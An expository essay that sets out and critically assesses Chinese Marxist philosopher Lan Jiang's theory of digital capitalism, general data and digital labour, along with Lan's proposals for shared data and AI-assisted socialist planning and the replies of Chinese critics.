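# Lan Jiang on the Dangers of AI and Data Concentration, and on Socialist Alternatives

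## Who Lan Jiang is and how Lan explains digital capitalism

Lan Jiang (蓝江) is a Marxist philosopher at Nanjing University in China who writes about digital capitalism, an economy in which profit depends on collecting, analysing and controlling data. Lan argues that people who use shopping apps, search engines and social media together produce a common stock of data, which a small number of companies own. In Lan's view, the danger of artificial intelligence comes more from this ownership than from the technology itself, and the remedy is to share the data among the people who produce it.

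Lan came to digital capitalism through French and Italian philosophy. *蓝江教授的国外马克思主义研究工作述评*, a survey of Lan's work on a Fudan University website, credits Lan with writing the first fairly complete Chinese account of the French philosopher Alain Badiou, in 2009, and with translating nine of Badiou's books. Lan also translated five books by Giorgio Agamben, the Italian philosopher who wrote about "bare life", meaning life without legal or political protection. Lan's first paper on digital capitalism came out in 2017. The book *General Data, Virtual Entities and Digital Capital*, whose title lists the main terms of Lan's theory, followed in 2020.

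The theory borrows a few ideas from Karl Marx. Surplus value is the value workers add beyond their wages. If a weaver covers her day's wage in five hours but works for ten, her employer keeps what she produces in the other five. Alienation, for Marx, means that people can lose control of what they make and come to face it as an outside power. "General intellect", a phrase from Marx's manuscripts of 1857–58, means the shared knowledge of a society once it has become a force of production.

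### From a user's traces to digital capital

A platform is a digital service, such as a shopping or video app, that users must go through to deal with one another. Users buy, post and collect ratings there through an account with a history, and Lan calls this digital identity a virtual entity (虚体). According to the Fudan survey, Lan thinks the virtual entity is hollowing out the bodily self and coming to rule over it. For instance, a courier whose account has stopped working may be fit and willing to work but still have no deliveries that day.

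Each virtual entity leaves traces, such as searches, purchases and pauses over a video. Cloud computers store and link these traces to form what Lan calls general data (一般数据), a pool that all users produce and no single user controls. Lan modelled the term on the general intellect and on Marx's "labour in general", which is labour considered apart from any particular trade. The parallel with the general intellect explains more, because general data are much like a shared language. Speaking a language doesn't make anyone its owner, and the language loses almost nothing when one person stops speaking it. Unlike a language, however, general data are held on a company's servers.

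That company takes possession of the whole pool and profits from it. At this point general data become digital capital, which Lan ranks as the third dominant form of capital, after industrial and financial capital. According to the survey, Lan holds that the network of traces also acquires a power independent of everyone who contributes to it, and that this power can act directly on industry and finance. For users, the same process is digital alienation, in which they lose control of the data they produce and the data then act on them from outside. Lan blames the relations of production, meaning who owns what, and not the technology itself. Lan's solution is therefore to share general data rather than reduce the amount of it.

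Wang Wenchen and Ma Mengxue (王文臣, 马梦雪, 2022) argue in *论大数据作为生产要素的资本化及其双重影响* that not all big data can become capital, just as Marx distinguished a capitalist from a small master who also owned tools. Their counterexample is the one-stop government portal, which handles a lot of data but has quite different effects. Lan's definition allows for this objection because it already requires someone to appropriate the data for profit.

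Xu Yanru (徐艳如) raises an objection that is harder to answer. In *当代西方左翼学者视域中的数字商品、数字劳动和数字资本*, Xu argues that Western left-wing theorists treat digital capital as an independent form and so separate it from the capital used in production and trade and from interest-bearing capital. Xu is not criticizing Lan, but the same objection could be made to Lan's idea of a "third form". A platform funded by advertising has power over firms that make things, but it also depends on their sales.

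### Labour as a historical category

In *A Critique of Digital Labor from the Perspective of Historical Materialism*, published in the journal *Makesizhuyi lilun xueke yanjiu* in 2021, Lan considers whether users who produce the pool are working, and argues that what counts as labour depends on the period. The English text comes from an unofficial mirror of a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences website. According to Marxism Research Network's *About This Site*, a language model translates the articles there and no editor revises them, so a reading of the text should not depend heavily on a single word.

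Lan gives the example of a girl who picks flowers and weaves a crown for her own head, an activity hardly separate from the rest of her day. If she did the same thing in a workshop that sells flower crowns, the division of labour around her would turn the same movements into labour and the rest of her time into leisure. Lan finds this idea in *The German Ideology*, where Marx uses the German word for "activity" (*Tätigkeit*) for what people did before the division of labour fixed it into "labour" (*Arbeit*).

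Capitalism added a common measure, money, and with it a test of whether an activity produces value. Activity that does is labour, and the rest is leisure or entertainment. Lan argues that digital capitalism adds a second test, whether an activity leaves data that a system can extract and analyse. Looking for a restaurant with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, leaves such data. An accidental sneeze does not, but it would if a phone listened for sneezes, which supports Lan's view that the boundary depends on the apparatus rather than the act. The data must also fit the network's technical protocols, because a platform cannot use a trace that no machine can read. Lan accepts that value remains a general measure alongside the second test, but much of what used to be leisure now counts as labour.

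Lan uses this argument to reject the best-known Marxist account of digital work, by the American theorist Michael Hardt and the Italian philosopher Antonio Negri. They call activities such as posting and forwarding "immaterial labour" because these produce knowledge, images, feelings and social relations, and they argue that such production has taken over the central role that factory work once had. Lan answers that the click is only the visible end of a long material chain of farms, factories, ports, warehouses and delivery firms, all now part of the same data network. Lan cites the British scholar David W. Hill, who observed that Amazon shoppers see their clicks and the parcel at the door but none of the work in between.

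This only partly refutes Hardt and Negri. In the passage Lan quotes, they claim a "hegemony or leading role" for immaterial production, and one sector can lead without the others disappearing. Lan argues more convincingly that the distinction between material and immaterial labour is no longer useful. When a warehouse worker's movements and a shopper's browsing feed the same system, calling the first material and the second immaterial does little to explain who gains from either. Other Chinese Marxists still use the older terms. Liu and Guo, in *Capital Valorization, Labor Alienation, and Algorithmic Power*, name Lan among the main Chinese critics of digital labour, yet they describe digital labour as the latest form of immaterial labour.

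### Ordering vegetables online

Lan illustrates the theory with the example of buying vegetables. In the 1980s or 1990s, someone who bought vegetables at a Chinese wet market was only consuming. When someone orders the same vegetables through an app, the purchase also produces data, including at least what they bought, how much, when, and the delivery address. The platform keeps this data and can analyse it.

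A single order is not informative by itself, but tens of thousands show how many white radishes people in an area eat, so growers can plan the next planting and avoid a glut. The system also records the sunlight, rain and soil nutrients for each mu (a fifteenth of a hectare) of radishes. An order placed in someone's free time thus helps determine how much a farm plants, which is what Lan means by saying that data cross the boundary between leisure and production.

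The example also helps explain the claim about power over industry, since the farmer may still own the land and the tools, but whoever holds the demand figures has a large say in what to sow. Lan adds that the efficiency and control of such a system far exceed anything that money and finance could mobilise, though the essay gives no figures for this. A supermarket chain with good sales records must also have had a weaker version of this power over its growers.

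The outcome in this story is good in itself, since less food rots. The problem is who may see the figures and on what terms. The example is good evidence that the customer's data are useful, but it doesn't show whether the customer, by tapping a screen, has created value in Marx's sense.

### Value or rent

Lan's test for digital labour is broad, perhaps too broad. Taken literally, the 2021 essay implies that a person sleeping with a fitness tracker on is doing digital labour, because the tracker produces a steady stream of machine-readable data. That may be a fair description of what platforms collect, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of their profit. Marx's theory measures value by labour time, and Lan never shows how an hour of scrolling becomes a quantity of value. Lan moves from the claim that data are "valuable", in the sense of useful to a platform, to the conclusion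 that searching in an app is no longer leisure.

Some Chinese Marxists deny that users' time online creates value. Song Xianping (宋宪萍), in *数据资本的利润来源及其极化效应*, argues that, monopoly aside, the value of data depends on the labour time socially necessary to produce them, not on how long users stay online. Song attributes the profit to the surplus labour of data workers. Yu Bin (余斌), in *“数字劳动”与“数字资本”的政治经济学分析*, rejects the terms "digital labour" and "digital capital". For Yu, data are only an object of labour, roughly as ore is for a smelter, and the software that acquires and processes them is the means of labour. Yu classes the hours people spend watching advertisements as "lost time", distinct from both labour time and free time.

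Chen and Lan argue the opposite in *Data, Labor, and Platform Capital*, where they class digital labour as productive. They define productive labour as labour that makes something useful, does so inside the capitalist mode of production, and has surplus value as its direct aim and product. The last condition is the hardest to establish. Nobody disputes that platforms exist to make a profit, and from this Chen and Lan infer that the labour behind the data yields surplus value. That inference is ordinary Marxism when applied to paid staff, but applied to unpaid users it assumes what Song and Yu deny.

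Marx held that a singer who sells her songs on her own account is an unproductive labourer, because she provides a service that people enjoy but does not increase anyone's capital. Wang Zanxin (王赞新, 2024) argues in *数字经济中的非生产劳动及其与资本的关系* that platforms have found a way to profit from this kind of unproductive labour, including pastimes that digital technology has turned from "activity" into "labour". This middle position would suit Lan rather well, because Lan could keep the whole historical argument and give up only the suggestion that every trace adds value.

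The philosopher Julian David Jonker, who writes outside Marxism, reports in *Is Data Labor?* that the everyday idea of work, which stresses effort and importance, does not generally favour counting data as work. Jonker thinks this explains why people hesitate to regulate data as labour, whereas labour law is concerned with the bargaining position of the two sides. Lan would presumably reply that the everyday idea is left over from the industrial age.

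The comparison of data with oil raises similar doubts. Lan's 2021 essay quotes with approval the Canadian theorist Nick Srnicek, who treats data as a raw material and users' activity as its natural source. If the comparison holds, users resemble the oilfield more than the drillers, and it is odd to call them labourers, since nobody works to put oil in the ground. In *A Three-Fold Logical Critique*, Wang Chen objects that the comparison hides the human labour in data and then treats data as ownerless, much as colonial powers once treated land.

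Chen and Lan also call the comparison "highly misleading", arguing that data are not a natural resource free for the taking. The second author is listed as Jiang Lan, but the essay does not give either author's university, and the name alone does not establish that this is the Nanjing philosopher. The criticism therefore may not reflect a change in the philosopher's view.

Rent is income from controlling access to something that others need, such as an oilfield. Yu thinks that treating data as a kind of land fits Marx better than treating them as capital, and Hao and Han call the whole system "digital rentier capitalism" in *The Triple Manifestations, Formation Mechanism, and Internal Contradictions of Digital Rentier Capitalism*. Chen and Lan also describe the platform as a would-be "mega-rentier". That need not contradict their view of labour, since a platform can take rent from surplus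 value that workers elsewhere produce. *利润·地租·价值* grants that rent theorists expose the enclosure of digital space but argues that they neglect how digital rent differs in kind from land rent. Lan's own theory suggests one such difference, since general data do not exist until users make them, whereas land exists before any tenant arrives.

Lan (蓝江, 2024) returns to the problem in *空间、时间与生命政治*, which describes three reorganisations of the form of value, in space, in time and in "biopolitics", the government of life. In the last, which belongs to digital platforms, the part of capital that pays for labour turns into "human capital", and platforms then "loot and harvest" some of it. At least in the English abstract, the wording suggests seizure more than production.

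Whether platforms profit from value that users create or from rent affects what users could ask for. If users create value, they are unpaid workers with a claim to wages. If platforms collect rent, users can object that a company has taken private control of something they made together, and paying them wages would not end that control. This second objection is enough to support Lan's call to share general data.

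## The harms Lan attributes to platforms, algorithms and AI

Lan's case against platforms begins with how hard they are to avoid, because a company can collect rent only from people who can't easily go elsewhere. *Critique of Digital Capitalism and the Reconstruction of Proletarian Collectivity*, a 2021 essay in the *Journal of Huazhong University of Science and Technology*, compares today's internet with that of the 1990s. Fewer people were online then, but they typed in addresses and moved around quite freely. Smartphone users tap an icon instead, and the company behind the app sets the terms on which they deal with one another. Lan's example is a teacher who lectured during the pandemic through Tencent Meeting, a Chinese video-call service. The teacher and students seemed to be the only ones there, but the platform was also present as a "monitoring eye" (machine translation).

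Lan makes the stronger claim that a few companies monopolise social life. Lan says that someone who doesn't use WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, "virtually ceases to exist", and that a shop that stays off the big shopping platforms struggles to survive. The argument is most convincing for messaging. People use WeChat because everyone they know uses it, so someone who quits on their own loses contact with many people without weakening WeChat's hold on the rest.

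Lan names Chinese companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and the delivery firm Meituan, alongside Facebook, Twitter and Amazon. Yet the essay opens by contrasting China, which it describes as building socialism, with Western countries caught in a "vicious circle" of shrinking welfare and outsourced industry. Lan never says whether Tencent does the same damage in China as Facebook does in the United States. If the damage comes from private ownership of the platform, as Lan's theory implies, then Tencent should do the same damage.

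Lan borrows an argument from the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek about Bill Gates to explain how platforms turn dependence into money. Žižek argues that Gates made his fortune because Microsoft made its products a near-universal standard and then charged millions of people for taking part in it. He rejects better software as the explanation, since Linux was free and some experts preferred it, and also low wages, since Microsoft paid its senior programmers extremely well. Lan thinks platforms profit in the same way. The parallel is loose, however, because people paid for Windows and pay nothing for WeChat, so much of a platform's rent must come from sellers and advertisers who want to reach its users.

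The shopping platforms Lan lists, Taobao, JD.com and Suning, compete with one another, which complicates the word "monopoly". Wang Dan and Gong Xiaoying (王丹, 龚晓莺, 2026), in *数字资本积累的流通偏向与价值创造阻滞*, describe Chinese platforms as caught in exhausting, "involuted" competition for traffic, but argue that they still draw "digital rent" from the businesses that make things. Platforms can compete and still collect rent if sellers can choose between them but need at least one. The claim that sellers depend on platforms as a group is weaker than a claim of monopoly and more plausible. It still needs empirical support, and Lan gives examples but no market shares or seller fees.

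### Working for a jackpot

In Lan's account of industrial capitalism, employers exploited workers by keeping the surplus, but wage work also gave workers some protection. They had a fairly steady income, and unions and labour law made it harder to cut their pay or dismiss them. The American political theorist Jodi Dean argues that platforms increasingly offer a prize in place of a wage. YouTube needs only a small paid staff, because anyone can upload a video and a few uploaders become rich. Lan's example is Li Ziqi, a Chinese video maker who became famous there. Many others make videos hoping to do as well, and the platform can use their videos whether or not they earn anything.

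Lan takes figures from Dean about fame on Twitter, where the singer Katy Perry had 94 million followers and the vast majority of users had no more than two hundred. This is good evidence that attention is very unequal, but it is little evidence about income, and Lan gives no figures for what creators earn. Lan also writes in one place that the top 1% of YouTube's users benefit, and in another quotes Dean's "80/20 rule", under which a fifth of the participants take most of the gains. These are very different distributions of gains. The claim that ordinary uploaders cannot earn any income is too strong, since YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels that pass its thresholds for subscribers and viewing. A proper test would compare earnings at each level of popularity with the hours people put in.

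Dean also compares platforms with publishing, where many people write novels and very few produce a bestseller. The comparison suggests that such unequal rewards existed before platforms. But a publisher earns nothing from the manuscripts it turns down, whereas a platform can gather data from a video whose maker earns nothing, and may sell advertising around it. This seems to be the best version of Lan's point, and it doesn't depend on whether uploading creates value in Marx's sense.

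Lan also argues that the jackpot model is breaking up stable employment and pushing wage earners into the "precariat", the economist Guy Standing's word for people who live from one insecure job to the next. This treats couriers and video makers as one group. A courier earns a fee for each delivery, which may be low and uncertain but isn't a prize, whereas a video maker can work for a year and earn nothing. Lan offers no employment figures, so the claim that platforms are breaking up stable employment remains a hypothesis.

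### Cells that people enter by choice

Lan agrees with Dean and the American philosopher Nancy Fraser that the internet divides workers. Antonio Negri had hoped it would unite them as factories did, but over greater distances. People who upload videos or take odd jobs online have no fixed employer to bargain with. Their dealings with one another are also too brief to produce the comradeship a workers' movement depends on.

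Algorithms then sort these isolated users into categories and show them news and replies that match their opinions, some of them from bots. Lan writes that users believe they are exchanging ideas with the whole world while each sits in a smaller and smaller room. Lan compares them to prisoners in the Panopticon, a design with cells around a central watchtower that Michel Foucault took as a model of modern power. Unlike Foucault's prisoners, who did not choose their cells, users enter the isolation of digital capitalism themselves. It is "something we fall into actively", as when people check how many views their video has without being told to. Following Dean, Lan traces this to individualism itself. Dean attributes people's anxiety and depression to their constant efforts to protect a "fragile individuality", rather than to intense competition. Lan adds that people who count their views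 and tips have stopped asking what creates the inequality between them.

The idea explains how a platform can keep people without coercion, but it is difficult to reconcile with the claim about monopoly. If a person without WeChat virtually ceases to exist, joining is hardly a free choice. Lan doesn't distinguish between joining a platform and spending time on it, but each claim could be true of one of these decisions. Someone may have little choice about installing an app but a good deal of choice about spending a third hour on it.

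Lan cites no study for the factual claim that users see only opinions they share, and the "only" is doubtful, since replies to political posts often include opposing views. The essay's opening examples, Occupy Wall Street in 2011 and the French Yellow Vests in 2018, raise a further difficulty. Lan presents them as signs that political struggle has returned, but both movements arose in the age of social media, and the Yellow Vests organised largely through Facebook. Perhaps such movements form quickly and then struggle to last. That would fit Lan's interest in organisation, but it is a different claim from saying that platforms keep people apart.

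### The digital scorched earth

In *Digital Scorched Earth and Surplus Data*, an essay in the journal *Qiusuo* (2023), Lan discusses what people notice around them. The essay begins with a passage about a four-hour wait at a small railway station, from lectures the German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave in 1929–30. The traveller reads the timetable, counts trees, draws figures in the sand and keeps looking at his watch. In Lan's reading, he had passed through the town every week without seeing it, because a train that runs on time reduces a town to a point on a route. It became a place for him only when he was bored. Lan connects this with Heidegger's later term *Gestell*, or "enframing", which describes how modern technology organises people and things as a stock ready for use, so that people arrange their lives around the apparatus.

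Lan takes the idea of "uprootedness" from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who thought it most acute among people who depend wholly on wages, and above all on piece rates, which force a worker to think constantly about small sums. The title comes from the American critic Jonathan Crary. His earlier book *24/7* describes an economy that reaches into sleep, for instance through drugs that let soldiers and workers get by on less of it. His *Scorched Earth* (2022) traces "scorch" to an Old French word for flaying, and defines scorched earth as a living place that has become barren and lost the ability to recover.

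Lan joins these into one story in which the timetable hid the town from Heidegger's traveller, the piece rate took up the attention of Weil's worker, and the screen now does both at any hour. Lan also changes Crary's metaphor by arguing that the true scorched earth is the internet, not the planet. The living earth still exists, but people who stare at their phones no longer see it. On the screen they meet others only through what Žižek calls the interface, and they can't be sure a real person is behind a profile. Žižek adds that digital machines "loot" users of their data. He likens these users to slaves and to women doing housework, who are also exploited outside wage labour.

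This is a philosophical reading, and it has to be assessed differently from the claims about shops and creators. Figures on screen time or loneliness could make it more or less plausible, but they couldn't settle whether a life lived through screens is uprooted, because that depends on what a rooted life is. The story does describe something familiar, since a traveller with a phone would probably never get bored enough to notice the town.

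But Heidegger's station dates from 1929 and Weil's factory had no computers. On Lan's own evidence, the loss began long before anyone collected user data, and so counts against industrial capitalism at least as much as against platforms. Lan accepts this continuity but considers the loss more complete in the digital stage. Lan hardly allows for uses of a screen that keep people rooted, such as a migrant worker's nightly video call to children in the village. The scorched earth metaphor also doesn't fit easily with Lan's hope of recovering something from surplus data, which platforms store but don't use, because ground that is scorched in Crary's sense can't recover.

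### Governing lives through data

In work on "digital biopolitics", Lan looks at the same loss of control from the perspective of those who govern. Foucault distinguished discipline, which trains people one by one, from a later technique he called security. A school uses discipline when it corrects each pupil's handwriting, while a health office that adjusts its policy to infection rates uses something closer to security, because it manages a population without correcting anyone in particular. According to the Fudan survey, Lan argues that security had not fully developed in Foucault's time and that digital technology has given it a new form. Lan's first paper on digital capitalism had already treated population statistics as the origin of the digital economy.

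A platform fits the description well. It can predict how many users will buy something and change prices or rankings until it gets the total it wants, without having to make any particular user buy. Researchers can test this part of Lan's argument by measuring how well companies predict behaviour and how far they alter it, but whether this amounts to control over life itself is a matter of interpretation.

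Another essay, from 2018, starts from Giorgio Agamben and is much more speculative. The survey reports Lan's claim that digital systems deprive people of their *Umwelt*, the surrounding world as a living creature experiences it, and that a person left with only "bare life" becomes a "monster" in the gaps between virtual entities. An everyday example might be an old man without a smartphone in a city where people are expected to use one for buses and clinics. Lan sees this figure as an outcast, a threat to the system and even the only way beyond it. It is hard to see how the old man could bring about such a change. Lan seems aware of the general problem, because the survey adds that Lan thinks a critique based on biopolitics alone misses capitalism's weak point. *对平台资本主义的重新认识和再批判* (蓝江, 2024) therefore combines biopolitics with political economy and historical materialism.

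### Generative AI, enclosure and colonialism

In the essays of 2021 and 2023, AI mainly means the algorithms that sort users, rank posts and predict behaviour. Neither essay deals with systems that write text or make pictures. The Chinese Marxist Huang Zaisheng takes up that subject in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the New Domain of Value Movement*, arguing that whoever owns the large models monopolises the "means of cognition". Companies build the models partly from what a whole society knows, keep them as private infrastructure, and charge customers by usage.

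Huang also describes a harm that the jackpot model leaves out, the loss of small but regular earnings. Huang cites research in which ChatGPT labelled tweets more accurately than human annotators. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a twentieth of the cost on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Huang expects such routine work to disappear while people with unusual creative skills earn more.

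Huang writes that technology companies, no longer satisfied with "data enclosure" and "data colonialism", have begun to produce synthetic data, which computers generate to imitate the statistical properties of real data. This is awkward for Lan, because if synthetic data could fully replace people's traces, general data would lose much of their importance and users would lose much of their claim. But synthetic data have to be modelled on real data, so companies still depend on human data, though less directly.

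The word "enclosure" recalls the fencing of common land, which turned shared fields into private property. Lan comes closest to this idea in the 2025 essay *新封建主义及其历史奥秘*, a response to Dean's view that capitalism may be declining into a "neo-feudalism" with new lords and new serfs. Lan objects that Dean defines this order too much by its politics, and sees its core as the conversion of "cloud domains" (云领地) into private property. The abstract does not use the term "digital enclosure" (数字圈地), but it describes much the same idea. Chen Jian (陈健, 2025), in *人工智能时代数字殖民主义的生成原因与中国应对*, makes almost the same claim about cloud domains and calls the process a new enclosure movement, in which users and smaller firms pay "cloud rent" to the owners. Hu Ying (胡莹, 2024), in *数字帝国主义视阈下美国的数字霸权批判*, lists digital enclosure among the methods by which American technology companies dominate other countries.

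The charge of "digital colonialism" (数字殖民) is Chen's and should not be attributed to Lan. Chen defines it as the use by Western powers and their technology companies of an early lead in data, platforms and technical standards to exploit and control developing countries. In Chen's account, capital that can no longer find enough profit at home moves abroad, where companies offer free services, collect users' data, and turn their control of platforms into monopoly profits. Chen's example of the hold of Google, Apple and Microsoft over search and operating systems is fair. But Chen also wrongly asserts that all countries' data must pass through the United States because the internet's main root server is there. Root servers help computers look up addresses and do not carry the traffic.

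Chen and Lan also disagree, at least implicitly, about who does the harm. Chen contrasts Western colonisers with China, whose digital projects abroad Chen says benefit developing countries, while Lan lists Alibaba alongside Amazon as a dominant platform. Lan judges platforms by who owns the data, so a Chinese platform in Africa would need the same scrutiny as an American one. Hu Yunhai (胡运海, 2026) is closer to Lan on this point. In *数据殖民主义的批判性反思*, Hu describes data colonialism as the extraction of data for profit, which doesn't require a colonising state.

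Writers outside Chinese Marxism also use this vocabulary. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, shows that digital rights activists in the Global South helped develop the idea of digital colonialism. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* lists several recent books that describe technology companies as empires, including one by Nick Srnicek, whose theory of platforms Lan relies on.

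### Open models and the monopoly claim

Free AI models are the most obvious evidence against extending the monopoly claim to AI. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without asking permission. Wang Xingfu (汪行福, 2025), in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek cast doubt on America's technical monopoly and its investors' hopes of profit by giving away strong models that had cost little to make. A company that tried to charge a high rent for a similar model would soon lose customers.

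Spending on data centres favours large companies, even when model weights are free. Very few companies can afford the computing power needed to train the leading models and serve them to millions of people. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (刘伟兵, 李文博, 2025), in *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度*, conclude that open-source communities resist capital's monopoly of knowledge but can hardly break its control over technology. Wen Xu (温旭, 2025), in *对象化数智劳动*, sees a contradiction between the public role of large models, which increasingly serve as infrastructure, and their private monopoly. Open weights ease this contradiction for the models themselves, but not for the machines needed to train and run them.

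Free models do even less about the kind of power that most concerns Lan. A start-up can download one, but that doesn't give it WeChat's users, their contacts or their purchase records. Wang Xingfu notes that DeepSeek's models soon ran inside existing web portals, cloud platforms and government systems. Many people therefore used these free models through services that other organisations already controlled.

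## Lan's proposals for shared data and socialist planning, and their critics

A company that gives away an AI model still keeps its users' data, and Lan's remedy starts with that data. According to the Fudan survey, Lan developed this remedy over several essays. In a 2018 article, Lan proposed that users should share the general data they produce together. In a later essay on social existence in the digital age, Lan called for "collaborative sharing" (协同共享), which means returning data networks to the connected individuals who take part in them. Lan thought only this could break the digital monopoly. In another essay, Lan placed hope for the future in "digital sharing" or "shared communism" (共享的共产主义).

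The wording grows bolder, but the survey describes no mechanism. "Sharing" could mean that anyone may read the data, that users jointly decide what happens to it, or that users receive part of the income. Letting anyone read WeChat messages would be a disaster for privacy, while paying users a dividend could leave Tencent in control. Lan's idea of returning the network to its participants fits joint control best. Joint control needs a body that can decide for a billion people and rules for those who disagree or want to leave, but the survey describes neither.

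Yu, who cites the 2018 article, doubts that people own data just because their behaviour gave rise to it. If drivers owned the records of their speed, the police could not use those records to fine them. This is an argument against giving each person ownership of their own data, which Lan doesn't propose. Another of Yu's arguments, made in reply to a different author who wants general data to belong to all digital workers, applies more directly to Lan's proposal. Yu writes that platforms, like all capital, should belong to society and not only to the people who use them. A delivery app changes the traffic and the shops for neighbours who have never ordered from it, so they have a reasonable claim to a say. Lan could accept this without giving up much, though if "society" is the owner, a state will probably act on its behalf.

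### Planning with AI

Lan went further in *人工智能与未来社会主义的可能性* ("AI and the Possibility of Future Socialism"). In a sentence that the Fudan survey quotes, Lan asks whether highly intelligent computation, based on mass data collection and feedback, could simulate a socialist outcome on an interface where people interact with AI. The Chinese phrase for the outcome makes little sense as printed and is probably a misprint for "an ideal socialist outcome". "Simulate" could mean something far less ambitious than running a whole economy. For example, a city could use a model to estimate how delivery times would change if couriers earned an hourly wage, then let its residents decide.

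According to Yu, Lan had already moved in that direction in 2018 by arguing that recommendations like Amazon's, which are computed from vast numbers of users' data, make capitalist production less blind and so lower the risk of overproduction. Yu replies that overproduction comes from the pursuit of surplus value, which better forecasts don't end. Both could be right, because forecasts can stop farmers from growing radishes that nobody orders but can't help when people want goods and don't earn enough to buy them.

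Planning with data also reopens the socialist calculation debate of the early twentieth century. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that if the state owns all the factories and land, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner then can't tell whether a tonne of steel does more good in a railway or in tractors. Friedrich Hayek added that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and that each of them can get what they need to know from prices without anyone collecting it all. Lan's example of vegetable orders addresses only a small part of this problem, because the orders show how many radishes people buy at today's price, but not whether the land, water and labour would be worth more in another use.

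Yang and Guo, in *Moving Beyond the Myth of "Digital Socialism"*, describe how Western theorists have tried to fill the gap. In a scheme by Daniel Saros, consumers submit lists of what they want to a "General Catalogue", workers' councils list what they can make, and an algorithm continually matches the two. Consumers state their preferences directly, so planners don't have to infer them from sales. But people can list more than they would choose if they had to give something up, so any such scheme needs a limit, such as a fixed budget of points. The points would then serve some of the functions of prices, though perhaps without the unequal incomes that shape market demand.

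The economist Xu Chenggang (许成钢, 2018), in *人工智能、工业革命与制度*, argues that big data and AI cannot revive a planned economy. Big data come from markets, so abolishing markets would cut off the supply. It would also damage the incentive to innovate. Some knowledge is "soft", meaning nobody can measure it or pass it on, as when a shopkeeper senses that a regular customer is in trouble. Xu also held that human reasoning is limited and that machines imitating it could do no better. This last argument is weaker now that AI systems outperform experts at many kinds of reasoning. The argument about markets doesn't depend on the machine's capability, because records of what people bought at various prices become less informative every year once market prices are gone.

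Other Chinese Marxists are more hopeful. *大数据技术体系与马克思未来社会理论* presents big data as a productive force that requires sharing across the whole of society, and predicts that it will remove commercial middlemen and let people produce according to need. That may be efficient, but efficiency alone doesn't make companies open their records. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* argues that socialists face another difficulty because people discover what AI is useful for only after deploying it. A simulation based on past behaviour has little evidence about uses that nobody has yet tried.

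### Surplus data and new algorithms

In the 2023 essay on the digital scorched earth, Lan looks for hope in the data that platforms leave unused. Platforms record nearly everything, even a page opened by accident, but their algorithms analyse only what the company can use. Most of the rest sits on servers, like archive files that nobody has opened for a century. Lan takes this comparison partly from Foucault, who worked on obscure documents among the Bastille records, and partly from Walter Benjamin, the German critic drawn to the refuse of Paris. In Lan's reading, both hoped that material left out of an orderly story could disrupt it.

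Users can't search this archive by browsing, because the interface shows them only what the platform has selected. Lan therefore turns from relations between people to "inter-objectivity", meaning direct communication between pieces of data or between objects. New algorithms based on it would intercept the ones that capital controls. Lan gives no example, but suppose a delivery company uses couriers' location signals only to set delivery times. Another algorithm could match those signals with weather and accident reports to show which deadlines lead to crashes, a pattern that no single courier could see.

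On this reading the idea is sensible, but it depends on access to signals stored on the company's servers. A researcher would need a law, a leak or the company's consent to use them. Lan doesn't explain who would write the new algorithms, who could inspect them, or who would choose which forgotten data to uncover. That choice matters because unused data can still be harmful. A few late-night searches, for example, might reveal an illness. The supply of unused data may also shrink, since a company that trains AI models has new reasons to use data it once ignored.

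Lan writes that people cannot defeat digital platforms through digital platforms, because the platforms belong to the same system, yet later calls for "a new platform". The two statements are compatible if the new platform has a different owner or purpose, but Lan specifies neither.

### Collectivity and the party

Forcing a company to open its servers takes political power, and the 2021 essay on proletarian collectivity discusses how people might gain it. Much of the relevant part reports other thinkers' views. Hardt and Negri put their hopes in the "multitude", people who cooperate through networks without a central leadership. Critics called this a revolution of "scattered sand". Lan says that by *Assembly* (2017), Hardt and Negri had accepted that such a movement needs leadership for its tactics, though not for its strategy. Badiou uses the example of Spartacus, whose slaves formed a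 military detachment to face the Roman cavalry, and Lan reads this as an argument for a vanguard. Dean wants a collective "we" to replace the individual "I", and openly calls for a Communist Party.

Lan's own view is clearest at the end, where Lan writes, without attributing the thought to anyone, that "only a Communist Party" can unite such isolated crowds against the bourgeoisie. The remark is brief and appears in a survey of foreign Marxism, but it fits Lan's other work. According to the Fudan survey, Lan had already argued that communism presupposes "commonality" (共同性), which conflicts with the place of the individual in modern political philosophy. Lan therefore probably agrees with Dean about organisation, although Lan's 2025 essay disputes Dean's theory of neo-feudalism.

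Lan's reason is that isolated people can't resist. This is a good reason to organise, but unions and cooperatives organise people too, and Lan would have to show why they can't organise that resistance. Lan also doesn't explain what the party would do with general data once it held power. This omission matters because a Communist Party has governed China since 1949, yet Lan still counts Tencent and Alibaba among the dominant platforms. Lan could reply that the essay concerns movements in capitalist countries, but the Chinese case still suggests that having a party in power is not enough to bring about the sharing Lan wants.

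### Chinese critics of digital socialism

Several Chinese Marxists reject "digital socialism" as a whole. Pan Na (潘娜, 2024), in *数字社会主义*, calls it a radical reformism coloured by technological utopianism. *数字社会主义是科学社会主义吗？* concludes that it is democratic socialism, not scientific socialism, because it neither fundamentally changes capitalist relations of production nor finds the right path to socialism. Yuan Hang (袁航, 2025), in *数字社会主义的迷思及其破除*, objects that its theorists apply public ownership only to digital means of production and leave other economic relations alone. These critics, like Yang and Guo, are writing about Western or foreign authors, and Yuan never names Lan, but some of their arguments also apply to Lan's proposals.

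The charge of reformism fits Lan poorly, because Lan blames the relations of production and wants a Communist Party. Yang and Guo themselves call for a revolution under such a party. They would probably object more to how broad a group Lan appeals to. Lan thinks platforms exploit every user, whereas Yang and Guo think only people who live by selling their labour are a revolutionary class. Yu makes a similar point against Western theories of digital labour, noting that Donald Trump and other rich people use platforms too.

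Two other criticisms are stronger. Yang and Guo attack "technological solutionism", the belief that the right algorithm can solve a social problem, and Lan's hope in new algorithms comes close to it. Lan's own point that every click relies on farms, factories and warehouses also supports Yuan's complaint about the rest of the economy, since sharing the data would leave all of these with their present owners. Lan could answer that sharing the demand figures would weaken their holder's power over the whole chain, but the warehouse workers would still have the same employer.

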